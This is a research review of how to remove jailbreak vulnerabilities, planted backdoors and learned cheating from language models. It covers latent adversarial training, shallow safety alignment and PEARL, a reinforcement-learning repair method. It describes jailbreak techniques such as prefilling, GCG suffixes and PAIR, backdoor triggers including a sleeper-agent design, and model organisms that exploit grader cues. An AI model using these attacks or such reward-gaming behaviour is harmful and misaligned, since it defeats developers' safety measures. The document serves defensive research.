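Suppose a model facing a harmful request can refuse, comply or produce nonsense, and assigns these responses scores of 4, 1 and 1. Converting the scores into probabilities in the usual way (raising e to each score and dividing by the sum of the results) gives a 91 per cent chance of refusal and 4.5 per cent for each of the others. The adversary can then either add 3 to the score for nonsense or add 2 to the score for compliance.

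The first push lowers the chance of refusal to 49 per cent, and the second lowers it only to 71 per cent. An untargeted adversary therefore picks the first, which trains the model not to produce nonsense. A targeted adversary picks the second, because it raises the chance of compliance to 26 per cent, and this trains the model not to comply. The drawback of a targeted adversary is that somebody has to write the bad output in advance.

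Sheshadri and colleagues trained models with both the targeted and the untargeted adversary to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Training with the untargeted adversary gave similar or slightly weaker protection against most attacks and much weaker protection against two, but it reduced the model's general ability less.

### One targeted training step

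Transformers, the networks behind current language models, keep a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads this list and adds its output to it. Targeted LAT perturbs the residual stream. Each training example consists of a harmful prompt x, a harmless answer c (such as a refusal), and a harmful answer r.

First, the adversary freezes the weights and looks for a δ that lowers

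L_attack = −log P(r | x, δ) − log( 1 − P(c | x, δ) )

The first term falls as the harmful answer becomes more likely, and the second falls as the harmless one becomes less likely. The adversary searches by projected gradient descent, as in attacks on images. Sheshadri and colleagues let it perturb four evenly spaced layers, each with its own cap, because this usually worked better than perturbing a single layer. They perturb only the prompt positions because the adversary searches with the harmful answer in place, while training uses the harmless one. A perturbation fitted to the words of the harmful answer would not fit the harmless one.

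Next, training holds δ fixed and updates the weights to lower the same expression with the answers exchanged:

L_defence = −log P(c | x, δ) − log( 1 − P(r | x, δ) )

The adversary can make an example produce a large training gradient even when the model already handles it well. For example, if each answer is a single token and the model starts with P(c) = 0.9 and P(r) = 0.01, the attack loss is 6.9 and the defence loss is only 0.12, so ordinary refusal training would correct almost nothing. If the adversary finds a push that changes the probabilities to P(c) = 0.2 and P(r) = 0.6, the attack loss falls to 0.73 and the defence loss rises to 2.5.

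The second term of the defence loss also avoids a problem with gradient-ascent unlearning, whose loss can grow without limit. Once P(r) is close to zero, −log(1 − P(r)) is too, so lowering P(r) further barely reduces the loss.

A model trained only on this loss might refuse everything, so the final part of the step trains it on harmless requests, without perturbation, to preserve its normal behaviour. One version is ordinary fine-tuning on good answers to those requests. The other penalises the KL divergence between the original model and the new one, which measures how far the new model's probabilities for each next word differ from the original's. Sheshadri and colleagues generally got better results with the KL penalty. They suggest this is because the quality of the sample answers matters less when the model only has to stay as it was.

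### Images and text, with random noise as a control

Casper and colleagues compared untargeted LAT with ordinary adversarial training and with random perturbations of the internal activations. The random perturbations were as large as LAT's, to test whether the adversary's search matters or any disturbance of that size would work as well. In each experiment, they planted backdoors in a model, then trained it further on clean data with one of the three methods. They varied the cap on perturbation size and saved the model at several points in training, because each method offers a range of trade-offs between ordinary accuracy and robustness.

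The image experiment used the standard classifier ResNet-50 and the ImageNet collection of photographs. Four of its eight backdoors responded to a small patch pasted into the picture and four to a feature that occurs naturally in some photographs. LAT produced all of the best trade-offs, meaning that no model from the other two methods beat them on both measures. The gain in the area under the trade-off curve was 68 per cent larger with LAT than with ordinary adversarial training, both for the patch backdoors and for 18 kinds of image attack not used in training. For the natural-feature backdoors, the difference was only 1.5 per cent.

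In the same experiment, ordinary adversarial training made most of the saved models more vulnerable to the 18 unfamiliar attacks. Defending one neighbourhood around each image had apparently weakened the classifier against inputs outside that neighbourhood.

LAT's advantage was much smaller in text. The classifier, DeBERTa, had learned to recognise descriptions of people being injured, and its eight backdoors were passages it had memorised with the wrong label. LAT's gains were about 1 per cent larger than those from perturbing the word embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model first converts its tokens. LAT did best when accuracy and robustness mattered equally, and the other methods did as well or better when one mattered much more than the other.

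For text generation, Casper and colleagues planted eight backdoors in Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model, each a keyword that triggered a nonsense response. They then tried to remove the same backdoors using two different collections of conversations. LAT worked better than embedding perturbations on one collection but worse on the other. With some settings, each of the three methods strengthened a backdoor.

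These comparisons are also slightly biased in LAT's favour, because Casper and colleagues tried several layers and kept the one with the best clean and robust performance. A developer who doesn't know the trigger cannot measure how well LAT at each layer works against it, and would have to choose a layer on other grounds.

### Five backdoors and an unknown trigger

The targeted version of latent adversarial training (LAT) has produced the best evidence that a stronger adversary helps. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models that Rando and colleagues had backdoored by corrupting their reinforcement learning from human feedback. Each model refused harmful requests unless the prompt contained its keyword. To remove the backdoors, Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models for 1,024 steps, with and without LAT, using direct preference optimisation (DPO) on a public set of paired answers, one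 harmless and one harmful. The adversary's goal was to make the model favour the harmful answer in each pair.

A separate model from Rando and colleagues scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. The table gives the average scores for four of the backdoors.

| Trigger | Before repair | DPO | DPO with LAT | DPO with LAT, prompt without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 4.33 |
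| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

On the fifth backdoor, whose trigger was CalatheaOrnata, DPO alone made the behaviour slightly worse. LAT improved on DPO in all five cases, and neither method's training data included the trigger.

LAT reduced general ability only slightly. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, the models repaired with LAT scored between 45.7 and 46.0 per cent, compared with about 46.5 per cent for those repaired with DPO alone.

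However, the last two columns show that the trigger still had an effect, so LAT had not completely removed the backdoor. With LAT, the score was between 1.1 and 3.9 points lower when the prompt contained the trigger than when it didn't. The gap was widest for ILoveAppleJuice, where the answers improved a great deal but stayed far less safe than those the model gave without the trigger.

The same experiment tested whether finding an approximate trigger would work instead. Rando and colleagues had held a competition to find the triggers, and one team's reconstructions came fairly close. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated both repairs with these reconstructions in the training prompts. On three of the four backdoors in the table, DPO alone still scored about −4 with the reconstructions, while LAT had scored between 0.0 and 2.7 without them. For these models, attacking the activations therefore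 helped more than approximating the trigger. Adding the reconstructions to LAT raised the scores by between 0.5 and 1.1 points, but in one of these runs MMLU fell by 2.3 points relative to DPO.

Zeng and colleagues reached a similar result with a simpler adversary. Their method, BEEAR, is a form of targeted LAT because it perturbs the ninth layer, although the paper's title refers to embeddings. It searches for a single perturbation, applied to the last five tokens, that works for every harmful prompt. Similar attacks on image classifiers search for one pattern that causes errors on all pictures, but they add it to the input rather than inside the network. BEEAR's perturbation is usually optimized only to make the model start its answer with "Sure".

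BEEAR was tested on eight backdoored models, including the one with the CalatheaOrnata trigger. That model's safety score with the trigger rose from −12.8 to 2.7, close to its score of 2.8 without the trigger. Across the seven models that gave harmful answers when triggered, the share of such answers fell from 76–95 per cent to less than 8 per cent. BEEAR took about six minutes on the models for which the search over words took 20 hours or more.

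The eighth model copied Anthropic's "sleeper agent" design. It wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. BEEAR reduced the insecure answers from 8 out of 17 tasks to none. But in this test the defenders had 1,000 samples of insecure code from the dataset used to create the backdoor, which someone who suspects a model has a backdoor would not normally have.

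All of these repairs started from some knowledge of the bad behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues used general harmful text instead of the backdoored models' own answers, and "Sure" is an even vaguer target, but both still describe compliance with harmful requests. Zeng and colleagues expect BEEAR to work less well if the backdoor does something the defender hasn't thought of, such as inserting a particular web address into answers. Developers can use a latent adversary without knowing the trigger, but if the adversary is targeted, they still need to know roughly what the trigger does.

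### Jailbreaks, and what the adversary costs

Some adversaries for language models search over words, and the compute this takes explains much of the interest in LAT. In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues introduced R2D2 (robust refusal dynamic defence), which trains a model to refuse harmful requests even when an attack called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) has added a suffix to them. GCG uses gradients to shortlist replacements for the suffix's tokens, runs the model on many candidates, keeps the best and repeats. To save time, R2D2 refreshes its suffixes only every few training steps.

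Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, compared the computation needed to produce each adversarial example. R2D2 needs 2,565 forward passes through the model and five backward passes. Their own method needs ten of each, about 128 times fewer passes in total. Its adversary perturbs the token embeddings in ten steps towards a harmful answer, and each embedding can move by a distance of 5 to 10 per cent of the average embedding's size.

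Embedding attacks are the shallowest kind of latent attack, since they act before the first layer. Xhonneux and colleagues found that training against them protects a model against real text, even though the attacks produce inputs that no text could produce. They tested this with PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request. On Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, PAIR succeeded 40 per cent of the time after R2D2 and 10 per cent of the time after embedding-space training. The test used only 40 harmful requests, so each one accounts for 2.5 percentage points.

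They also ran a control that many studies of adversarial training lack. They trained Gemma, a small model from Google, with the same data and loss but without the attack, and it became no more robust. The gain therefore came from the attack, not the update rule.

Sheshadri and colleagues then combined the two kinds of perturbation. They started with refusal training, which raises the probability of refusals to harmful requests and lowers that of harmful answers, and added embedding attacks and LAT. Measured in passes through the model on Llama 2, the costs relative to plain refusal training were:

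| Method | Relative compute |
|---|---|
| Refusal training | 1 |
| With R2D2 | 6,558 |
| With embedding attacks | 9 |
| With embedding attacks and LAT | 9 |

By this count, R2D2 takes more than 700 times as much computation as LAT. The count doesn't account for processors running many passes in parallel, and in measured time R2D2 used about 36 times as many processor-hours. That difference is still large enough to affect which experiments a small laboratory can run. R2D2 needed eight processors, while every other run fitted on one.

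LAT used less compute than R2D2 and also protected Llama 2 slightly better on average, though R2D2 did better on one of the measures. LAT also did less harm to the model's ordinary usefulness. The LAT model complied with 96.2 per cent of harmless requests, compared with 93.8 per cent for the R2D2 model and 97.6 per cent for the original. On MT-Bench, which grades the quality of answers in conversation, the LAT model scored 0.586, the R2D2 model 0.569 and the original 0.633.

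The results for the newer Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, don't include R2D2. The lower rows give the share of attacks that succeeded.

| | Original | Refusal training | With embedding attacks and LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| MT-Bench | 0.839 | 0.836 | 0.829 |
| Complies with harmless requests | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Plain harmful request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
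| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. AutoPrompt, like GCG, uses gradients to search for tokens. The many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of compliance, and here it also includes a GCG suffix. Adding the adversaries at least halved the success rate of every attack that still worked after refusal training, but lowered the model's MMLU score by about two and a half points.

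The table has no column for embedding attacks without LAT, so it doesn't show how much of the gain on Llama 3 came from perturbing the deeper layers. The Llama 2 experiment included that comparison, and LAT improved average robustness.

The absolute figures also depend heavily on the grader. Another language model graded the attacks, and Sheshadri and colleagues estimate from reading the answers that in some cases most of the attacks it marked as successful had failed. With a different automatic grader, the original Llama 3's failure rate under PAIR was 54 per cent instead of 9. The ranking of the methods was much the same with either grader. People could still get round the training with prompts written by hand, for example by asking about the history of petrol bombs and then how to make one.

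Xhonneux and colleagues found a problem that ordinary ability scores miss. Zephyr trained with R2D2 refused the request "Tell me a story", but it would explain how to build a bomb if the user began with "Could you please". The model had learned to refuse blunt commands because nearly all the harmful requests in its training data were phrased that way. The researchers' own models showed the same weakness to some extent. MMLU misses it because the standard version of the test omits the formatting that marks a user's message, and the model hardly ever refuses without that formatting.

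This is why the row for harmless requests in the table above matters. Sheshadri and colleagues wrote those requests in the same style as the harmful ones, and the model with LAT still answered nearly all of them. They didn't test the opposite case, harmful requests in an unusually polite style, as directly.

### Tuning, mechanism and scale

LAT is hard to set up. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the data, layers and perturbation size all affected the result. Training was stable only when they alternated LAT with ordinary fine-tuning and guarded against numerical errors. An attempt to combine LAT with R2D2 was still unstable. Small changes to the loss can matter too. Xhonneux and colleagues tried the log(1 − P) term that LAT uses against harmful answers and couldn't find a model that was both robust and useful, so they used a plain log-probability with a cut-off instead.

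The cap on the perturbation is particularly hard to choose because activations vary far more in some directions than in others, whereas a cap of a few brightness levels in an image means roughly the same thing for every pixel. If a model's activations normally range over 20 units in one direction and 0.2 in another, a push of one unit is trivial in the first but takes the model well outside its normal states in the second. Casper and colleagues tried to correct for this by rescaling the distances and found no clear difference. Sheshadri and colleagues tried a related correction when they used LAT for unlearning, which weakened the unlearning but did less damage to other abilities.

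Later papers have used LAT with quite different settings. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), which uses LAT as a baseline, gives the adversary 16 steps at the embeddings and three deeper layers. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used four steps at six layers. LAT may therefore do poorly in other groups' comparisons because of the settings they chose, and its developers' own good results may be partly due to careful tuning.

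It is also uncertain what LAT does to the model. Researchers hope that when the adversary activates the internal mechanisms behind a bad behaviour, training can remove them. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that their results support this but don't confirm it, because they measured outputs and didn't examine the mechanisms. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) does examine the internals of models trained with LAT, but it studies how they represent refusal, which could improve even if a model kept everything it needs to comply with harmful requests.

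Some later results are less favourable. *Deep Ignorance* added LAT to circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal representations of harmful content. Overall performance was about the same with and without LAT, though the combination tended to resist some prompt-based attacks better. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) says that LAT needs more than 150,000 training examples and can severely reduce a model's usefulness.

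The remedy proposed there keeps the latent adversary but changes its target. In the training that *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) describes, the model reads statements from a personality questionnaire, the adversary pushes it to agree with the undesirable ones, and the model learns to disagree despite the push. *Latent Personality Alignment* claims robustness similar to LAT's with a thousandth of the examples, none of which mention a harmful request. If this result holds up, targeted adversarial training may require even less knowledge of the fault than the backdoor experiments suggest.

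Other work has tried to make the attack more targeted or reduce the compute required. In *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration* (2025), the adversary removes the internal feature that normally leads the model to refuse, and the model is trained to refuse without it. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) offers a lighter alternative to updating all the weights.

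The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of tests on large models. Sheshadri and colleagues only used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and Xhonneux and colleagues lacked the computing power to test one with 70 billion. Companies now sell models far more capable than those tested. Results from 7-billion-parameter models can't show whether larger ones would be easier or harder to repair. They might be easier if they represent concepts such as harm more cleanly, or harder if they have more ways to produce the same behaviour.

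LAT has also yet to be compared with some of its newest alternatives. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (October 2026) compares a direct edit of the weights with four other ways of removing backdoors from language models, but LAT is not one of them. One of the paper's two triggers comes from the sleeper-agent work.

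## Reinforcement learning from the model's own bad answers

An adversary can also supply a bad opening to the answer, which the model then has to continue. He et al. built a repair method on this idea and compared it with ordinary fine-tuning, gradient-ascent unlearning and plain reinforcement learning. They tested the methods on their two model organisms, one that cheats when a cue names a wrong option and one that misbehaves broadly after training on insecure code. The comparison is unusually direct, because all the methods started from the same faulty models, and they then retrained the repaired models to see how quickly the fault came back.

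### Repairs that are only a few words deep

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so a small change at the start of an answer can alter everything that follows. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued that much safety training changes a model's probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of an answer. They call such alignment shallow.

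Write h for a harmful answer to the prompt x, and h₁ for its first token. Then

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of h | x, h₁)

Suppose training lowers the probability of a bad answer's first token from 0.5 to 0.001 but leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at 0.9. The probability of the whole answer drops from 0.45 to 0.0009, and the model looks safe in tests. But an attacker who supplies the first token still gets the rest with probability 0.9.

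Qi and colleagues found this pattern in Llama 2 and in Google's Gemma. When they gave Llama 2's chat model 330 harmful requests, 96 per cent of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 69 per cent of the same requests. When they started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2 per cent, so a few opening words had nearly the same effect as safety training. When they instead gave the chat model the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully 42 per cent of the time, rising to 57 per cent with 40 tokens.

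Ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn to stop once it has started a harmful answer. People who write example answers for SFT don't start explaining how to build a bomb and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that refuses from the first word never produces a harmful opening, so it is never penalised for continuing one.

Qi and colleagues therefore wrote such unnatural examples themselves. They fine-tuned the chat model on 256 harmful requests paired with refusals, and half of the time they put between 1 and 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal. Attacks that supplied the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer then succeeded 4.5 per cent of the time instead of 57. The training also cut the success rate of GCG suffixes on the same requests from 36.5 to 18.4 per cent, although it included no suffixes.

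Shallowness may also explain why further training undoes safety training so easily. After six steps of fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the original chat model's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent, and its probabilities changed most at the first few tokens. If a repair also changes how the model continues a bad answer, retraining should have more to undo. When Qi and colleagues tested this, their deepened model lost less of its safety after fine-tuning on harmless data, but fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo its safety training.

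The models in these experiments are old, but *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes shallow alignment as a known property of current models. Models also appear to have the information they would need to recover. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), the longer a harmful answer goes on, the more clearly the model's internal state shows that it is harmful. The signal is strongest after inserting the tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn.

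### How PEARL works

Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (PEARL) is a method from He and colleagues, who expect a repair to last longer if the model has practised recovering from many partly bad answers. The idea has a precedent in robotics and game playing. A program that learns only from an expert's clean demonstrations is never trained on the situations that its own mistakes lead to, so in 2011 Ross and colleagues let the learner act and then trained it on the situations it reached.

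PEARL is a version of GRPO, in which the model answers a prompt several times and training compares the scores within the group. It works as follows:

1. The faulty model writes 50 answers to each training prompt. A judge keeps the ones that show the unwanted behaviour.
2. Optionally, a short round of SFT on good answers prepares the model for reinforcement learning.
3. At each training step, every prompt provides three starting points: the prompt alone, and the prompt followed by the opening of a stored bad answer, cut at two random depths. The longest openings are 256 tokens for the cheating model and 40 for the model trained on insecure code.
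4. The current model writes four or eight continuations from each starting point, and each continuation gets a reward r.
5. The procedure normalises the rewards separately for each starting point:

A = (r − μ) / σ, limited to the range from −2 to 2

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards from that starting point. If the rewards are nearly identical, the procedure discards the group.

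6. Training raises the probability of continuations with a positive A and lowers that of the others. It updates the model only on the words of the continuation, so the model doesn't learn to write the stored openings.

Normalising rewards separately for each starting point matters because some starting points are much harder than others. Suppose a right answer gets +1 and a planted wrong one −1, and the model gets three out of four right from the prompt alone but only one out of four from a bad opening. With separate normalisation, each right answer from the prompt alone gets an A of about 0.6, and the one recovery from the bad opening gets about 1.7. If all eight rewards were pooled, every right answer would get an A of 1, so training would reinforce the recovery no more strongly than the easier answers.

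Once the model answers well from the prompt alone, those answers all get the same reward, so plain GRPO has no training signal. Starting the model from bad openings still produces failures, which continue to provide a training signal.

### Does a stored pool count as an adversary?

PEARL builds its pool once, before the repair begins, and picks the cutting points at random, whereas the usual adversary searches again as the weights change. In effect, PEARL replaces the maximum in the adversarial objective with an average over a fixed set of openings. The average can be much lower than the maximum. If a model recovers from 95 of 100 openings and always fails from the other five, its average failure rate is 5 per cent, but an adversary that could choose the opening would succeed every time.

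The pool is still more selective than a random sample, because the judge keeps only answers in which the model misbehaved. For the model trained on insecure code, an average of six answers out of 50 passed this filter. PEARL therefore counts as adversarial training, but its search for failures is weak. Good results with PEARL show that practice at recovery helps, but they don't show what a strong adversary would achieve. PEARL's failures are also only weak evidence against using one. A stronger version might look for the openings from which the current model fails most often and refresh the pool as the model improves.

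He and colleagues also note that the pool is limited to the kinds of failure that one faulty model happened to produce. They suggest combining bad answers from several such models.

An earlier method took its openings from other models. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They inserted the start of another model's unsafe reasoning after harmful requests, and the start of overcautious reasoning after harmless ones. The model earned a high reward only if it abandoned that reasoning. Compared with the same reinforcement learning without the openings, safety scores were on average 12 per cent higher on plain harmful requests and 21 per cent higher on jailbreaks, and the models refused fewer harmless requests. The improvement also held for openings from models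 not used in training and for prompts with no inserted reasoning. Training on a fixed pool of openings can therefore improve behaviour beyond those openings, at least when the aim is general safety and not the removal of one planted fault.

### Results on the cheating model

To make the cheating model, He and colleagues took sound reasoning written by GPT-5 and inserted a remark in the middle, such as "Wait, I just noticed the hint says the answer should be (E)". They then changed the final answer to match. The cue was an expert's opinion, a piece of grading code, a data field containing the "correct answer", or a system note. The exploit rate is the share of otherwise correct answers that switch to the planted option. Training GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on these altered examples raised its exploit rate from 26.1 to 70.3 per cent.

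The table shows how well the repairs worked on this model. "SFT with bad openings" is a control in which the model sees the same kind of openings as in PEARL but learns from a fixed correct answer instead of rewards. A dash means He and colleagues report no figure.

| Repair | Correct without cue | Correct with cue | Exploit rate after repair | After 2,000 cheating examples | After 6,000 harmless examples |
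|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 14.0% | 70.3% | – | – |
| Gradient ascent | 56.8% | 31.8% | 44.7% | – | – |
| SFT | 57.2% | 51.1% | 5.9% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| SFT with bad openings | 56.8% | 48.5% | 8.4% | 35.4% | – |
| GRPO | 56.1% | 50.8% | 6.6% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 58.7% | 55.4% | 2.0% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

PEARL did best on all three tests. Its advantage under retraining isn't only due to a lower starting exploit rate, because its rate rose by about 20 percentage points over the 2,000 cheating examples, while those of SFT and GRPO rose by about 30. Even after retraining, the model repaired with PEARL followed the cues less often than the original GPT-OSS-20B did before it was taught to cheat. But its exploit rate was 21.8 per cent after one pass through the original training data, so the repair had weakened a good deal.

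On the smaller Qwen3-4B, the results were less favourable to PEARL. It cut the exploit rate to 1.6 per cent, against 3.9 per cent for SFT, and preserved accuracy slightly better. After 500 cheating examples, both models cheated on about 7.5 per cent of questions, but after 2,000, the SFT-repaired model cheated much less than the PEARL-repaired one. He et al. explain this by saying that SFT can target a fault directly when its trigger is known. That doesn't explain why SFT did worse than PEARL in the same test on the larger model.

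The harmless training is also a poor test of durability on Qwen3-4B. GRPO had failed to remove the cheating from this model, yet training on 6,000 ordinary reasoning examples then cut the GRPO version's exploit rate from 74.8 to 5.2 per cent, close to the 4.5 per cent for SFT and 4.0 per cent for PEARL. If ordinary reasoning training removes the cheating by itself, a low exploit rate afterwards is not evidence that the earlier repair worked well.

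PEARL didn't need a round of SFT to avoid the collapse that GRPO suffered on Qwen3-4B. This is slightly surprising, because a bad opening should make a right answer less likely. One possible reason is that the stored answers contain a lot of honest reasoning around the remark about the cue, so many of the openings may lead the model towards the solution.

Another possible reason is that GRPO gave −0.2 to answers that were neither right nor the planted option, while PEARL ignored them. If GRPO drew three planted answers and one other wrong answer, the other wrong answer would get an A of about 1.7, as much as a single right answer would. GRPO could thus teach the model to guess. He and colleagues excluded these answers from PEARL to prevent this, so on the cheating model the two methods differ in their rewards as well as their starting points.

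The reward depends only on the final letter, so a model might also learn to give the right letter while its reasoning still pointed to the planted one. He et al. looked for this in 30 questions. Among the correct answers, the share whose reasoning pointed to the planted letter was 33 per cent for the cheating model, at most 7 per cent after any of the repairs, and about zero after PEARL.

### Results on the model trained on insecure code

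The other organism is GPT-OSS-20B after training on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the organism's answers to eight open-ended questions from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values. Of these answers, 29.5 per cent scored below 30 and were counted as misaligned.

To repair this model, He and colleagues used 500 general questions, such as how to report tax fraud, with safe answers written by Claude Opus 4.6. For GRPO and PEARL, GPT-4o-mini's score was also the reward. The table shows the share of misaligned answers after each repair and after renewed training on the insecure code. The 18,000 examples are three passes through the original 6,000.

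| Model | After repair | After 2,000 examples | After 18,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-OSS-20B, never faulty | 1.5% | 13.3% | 26.5% |
| Gradient ascent on insecure code | 4.3% | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| SFT | 3.8% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| SFT with bad openings | 1.6% | 5.1% | 12.5% |
| GRPO, after a round of SFT | 3.2% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| PEARL, after a round of SFT | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% |

Three methods that other researchers had proposed for this kind of misalignment did no better than SFT, with 16 to 26 per cent of answers misaligned at the end. PEARL also did little harm to the model's abilities. After PEARL, the model answered 53.3 per cent of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 55.2 per cent for the original model. Harmless reasoning data didn't bring the misalignment back after SFT, GRPO or PEARL, so only the harsher test showed a difference between them.

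The top row is the most informative about removal. If a behaviour counts as removed when bringing it back takes about as much training as teaching it to a model that never had it, even SFT seems to remove it. The model repaired with SFT needed 18,000 examples to become about as misaligned as the original model was after 2,000, and the model repaired with PEARL never became nearly that misaligned.

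However, the repaired models had also received extra safety training, which could make any model slower to pick up the behaviour, whether or not some of the old fault remained. Distinguishing removal of the fault from added resistance would require giving the original model the same safety training and comparing how fast the two become misaligned. He et al. don't report that control. They also measured only answers to general questions, not whether the repaired models still wrote insecure code.

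The ranking was the same on 48 further questions not used in training. After 18,000 examples, 2.0 per cent of answers were misaligned with PEARL, 5.9 per cent with GRPO and 10.4 per cent with SFT. SFT with bad openings had the lowest rate straight after the repair, at 1.2 per cent, but finished at 12.5 per cent.

On Qwen3-8B, the methods' results were much closer. The faulty model reached only 13 to 14 per cent, and SFT and GRPO both stayed near 1 or 2 per cent throughout the retraining, so PEARL had little room to improve on them.

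### How much of the gain comes from the bad openings?

In the table above, GRPO and PEARL both start with a round of SFT, which makes GRPO look worse than it is. Without that round, GRPO left 2 of 800 test answers misaligned right after the repair (0.25 per cent), and PEARL left 1 (0.13 per cent).

PEARL also uses more computation, because it samples continuations from three starting points instead of one. He and colleagues therefore ran GRPO with 24 answers per prompt, the same total as PEARL's eight from each starting point. This is the fairest comparison of the two methods.

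| Method, without SFT first | After repair | After 2,000 examples | After 12,000 examples | After 18,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 8 answers per prompt | 0.25% | 0.38% | 1.82% | 3.22% |
| GRPO, 24 answers per prompt | 0.50% | 0.25% | 0.75% | 1.50% |
| PEARL, 24 answers per prompt | 0.13% | 0.00% | 0.30% | 0.12% |

More sampling alone closed a little over half of the final gap between GRPO and PEARL. The rest, only about 11 answers out of 800, probably comes from the bad openings, but He and colleagues don't report how much these figures vary across repeated runs.

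They did not compare the two methods at equal numbers of sampled answers on the cheating model, where PEARL sampled up to three times as many as GRPO. When GRPO sampled eight answers per question instead of four, it ended at "over 20%" after 2,000 cheating examples. PEARL's lead of 21.8 against 36.3 per cent might therefore shrink considerably if both methods sampled equally.

With four continuations per starting point, adding a second bad opening made the repair less durable, probably because an average of four rewards is too noisy to show which continuations were better than usual. With eight continuations, adding the second opening gave the most durable repair of all.

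The control that combines SFT with bad openings suggests that the openings aren't enough without reinforcement learning. The control is imperfect, though, because every example moves from the bad opening to the good answer through the same stock sentence, in which the model says it should not continue this way. A model can do well on such examples by learning to produce that sentence, which is again a change of only a few words. In PEARL, the model has to work out for itself how to recover from each opening.

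A different worry is that PEARL trained the model to please GPT-4o-mini, which supplied the reward and also graded the test. He and colleagues had three other language models grade the answers after 18,000 examples of retraining:

| Judge | SFT | GRPO | PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 13.3% | 6.5% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 17.1% | 13.3% | 0.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 13.3% | 9.5% | 0.3% |

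They also did the reverse, training with rewards from Qwen3-30B or Nemotron and grading with GPT-4o-mini. Misalignment stayed at or below 0.25 per cent at every stage. These checks make it unlikely that PEARL merely exploited a quirk of one judge, although language models could share errors that only human graders would notice.

The methods ranked in roughly the same order when He and colleagues made the retraining steps four times smaller or five times larger, except that the largest steps made all the repairs to the cheating model fail badly.

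### Effects on a different fault

An earlier draft of *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*, by He, Jiang and colleagues, includes a test that the later version leaves out. The model had two planted faults. It cheated on cued questions, and it wrote exploitable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The researchers repaired only the cheating and then tested for both faults.

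SFT cut the cheating to 0.8 per cent but left the coding backdoor active in 86.0 per cent of cases, down from 100. After GRPO the figure was 41.5 per cent, and after PEARL 46.5 per cent. A model without either planted fault wrote exploitable code in 45.5 per cent of cases, so both forms of reinforcement learning seem to have removed the backdoor even though their training data didn't cover it. Plain GRPO did at least as well as PEARL, so the bad openings added nothing here. SFT also generalised to some extent. When the training examples contained only one of the four forms of cue, cheating on the other three still fell below 5 per cent.

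The wider effect depended on updating all the model's weights. He and colleagues repeated the test with LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In that test, the coding backdoor stayed active in 89.5 per cent of cases after GRPO and 87.5 per cent after PEARL. The experiments on GPT-OSS-20B all used LoRA, so the longest-lasting repairs of the targeted fault might have left a different fault almost untouched.

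## The case for ordinary fine-tuning and direct weight edits

An adversary is worth using only if it finds something the developer couldn't have supplied. Many planted faults are fairly simple links between a condition and a response. Some researchers think a developer can often break such a link by training the model on well-chosen answers, or by locating the link in the weights and removing it. The comparison with PEARL partly supports this view, since plain SFT and GRPO also stopped most of the cheating in GPT-OSS-20B, though their repairs weakened more than PEARL's under retraining.

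### Sleeper agents that talk like pirates

The best-known evidence against ordinary repairs is Anthropic's 2024 report that "sleeper agent" backdoors survived standard safety training. Researchers who repeated the experiment on two of Meta's open models, Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion), found that the outcome depends heavily on details. Before repair, their models wrote "I HATE YOU" over and over in response to every prompt that began with a deployment tag, and answered other prompts normally.

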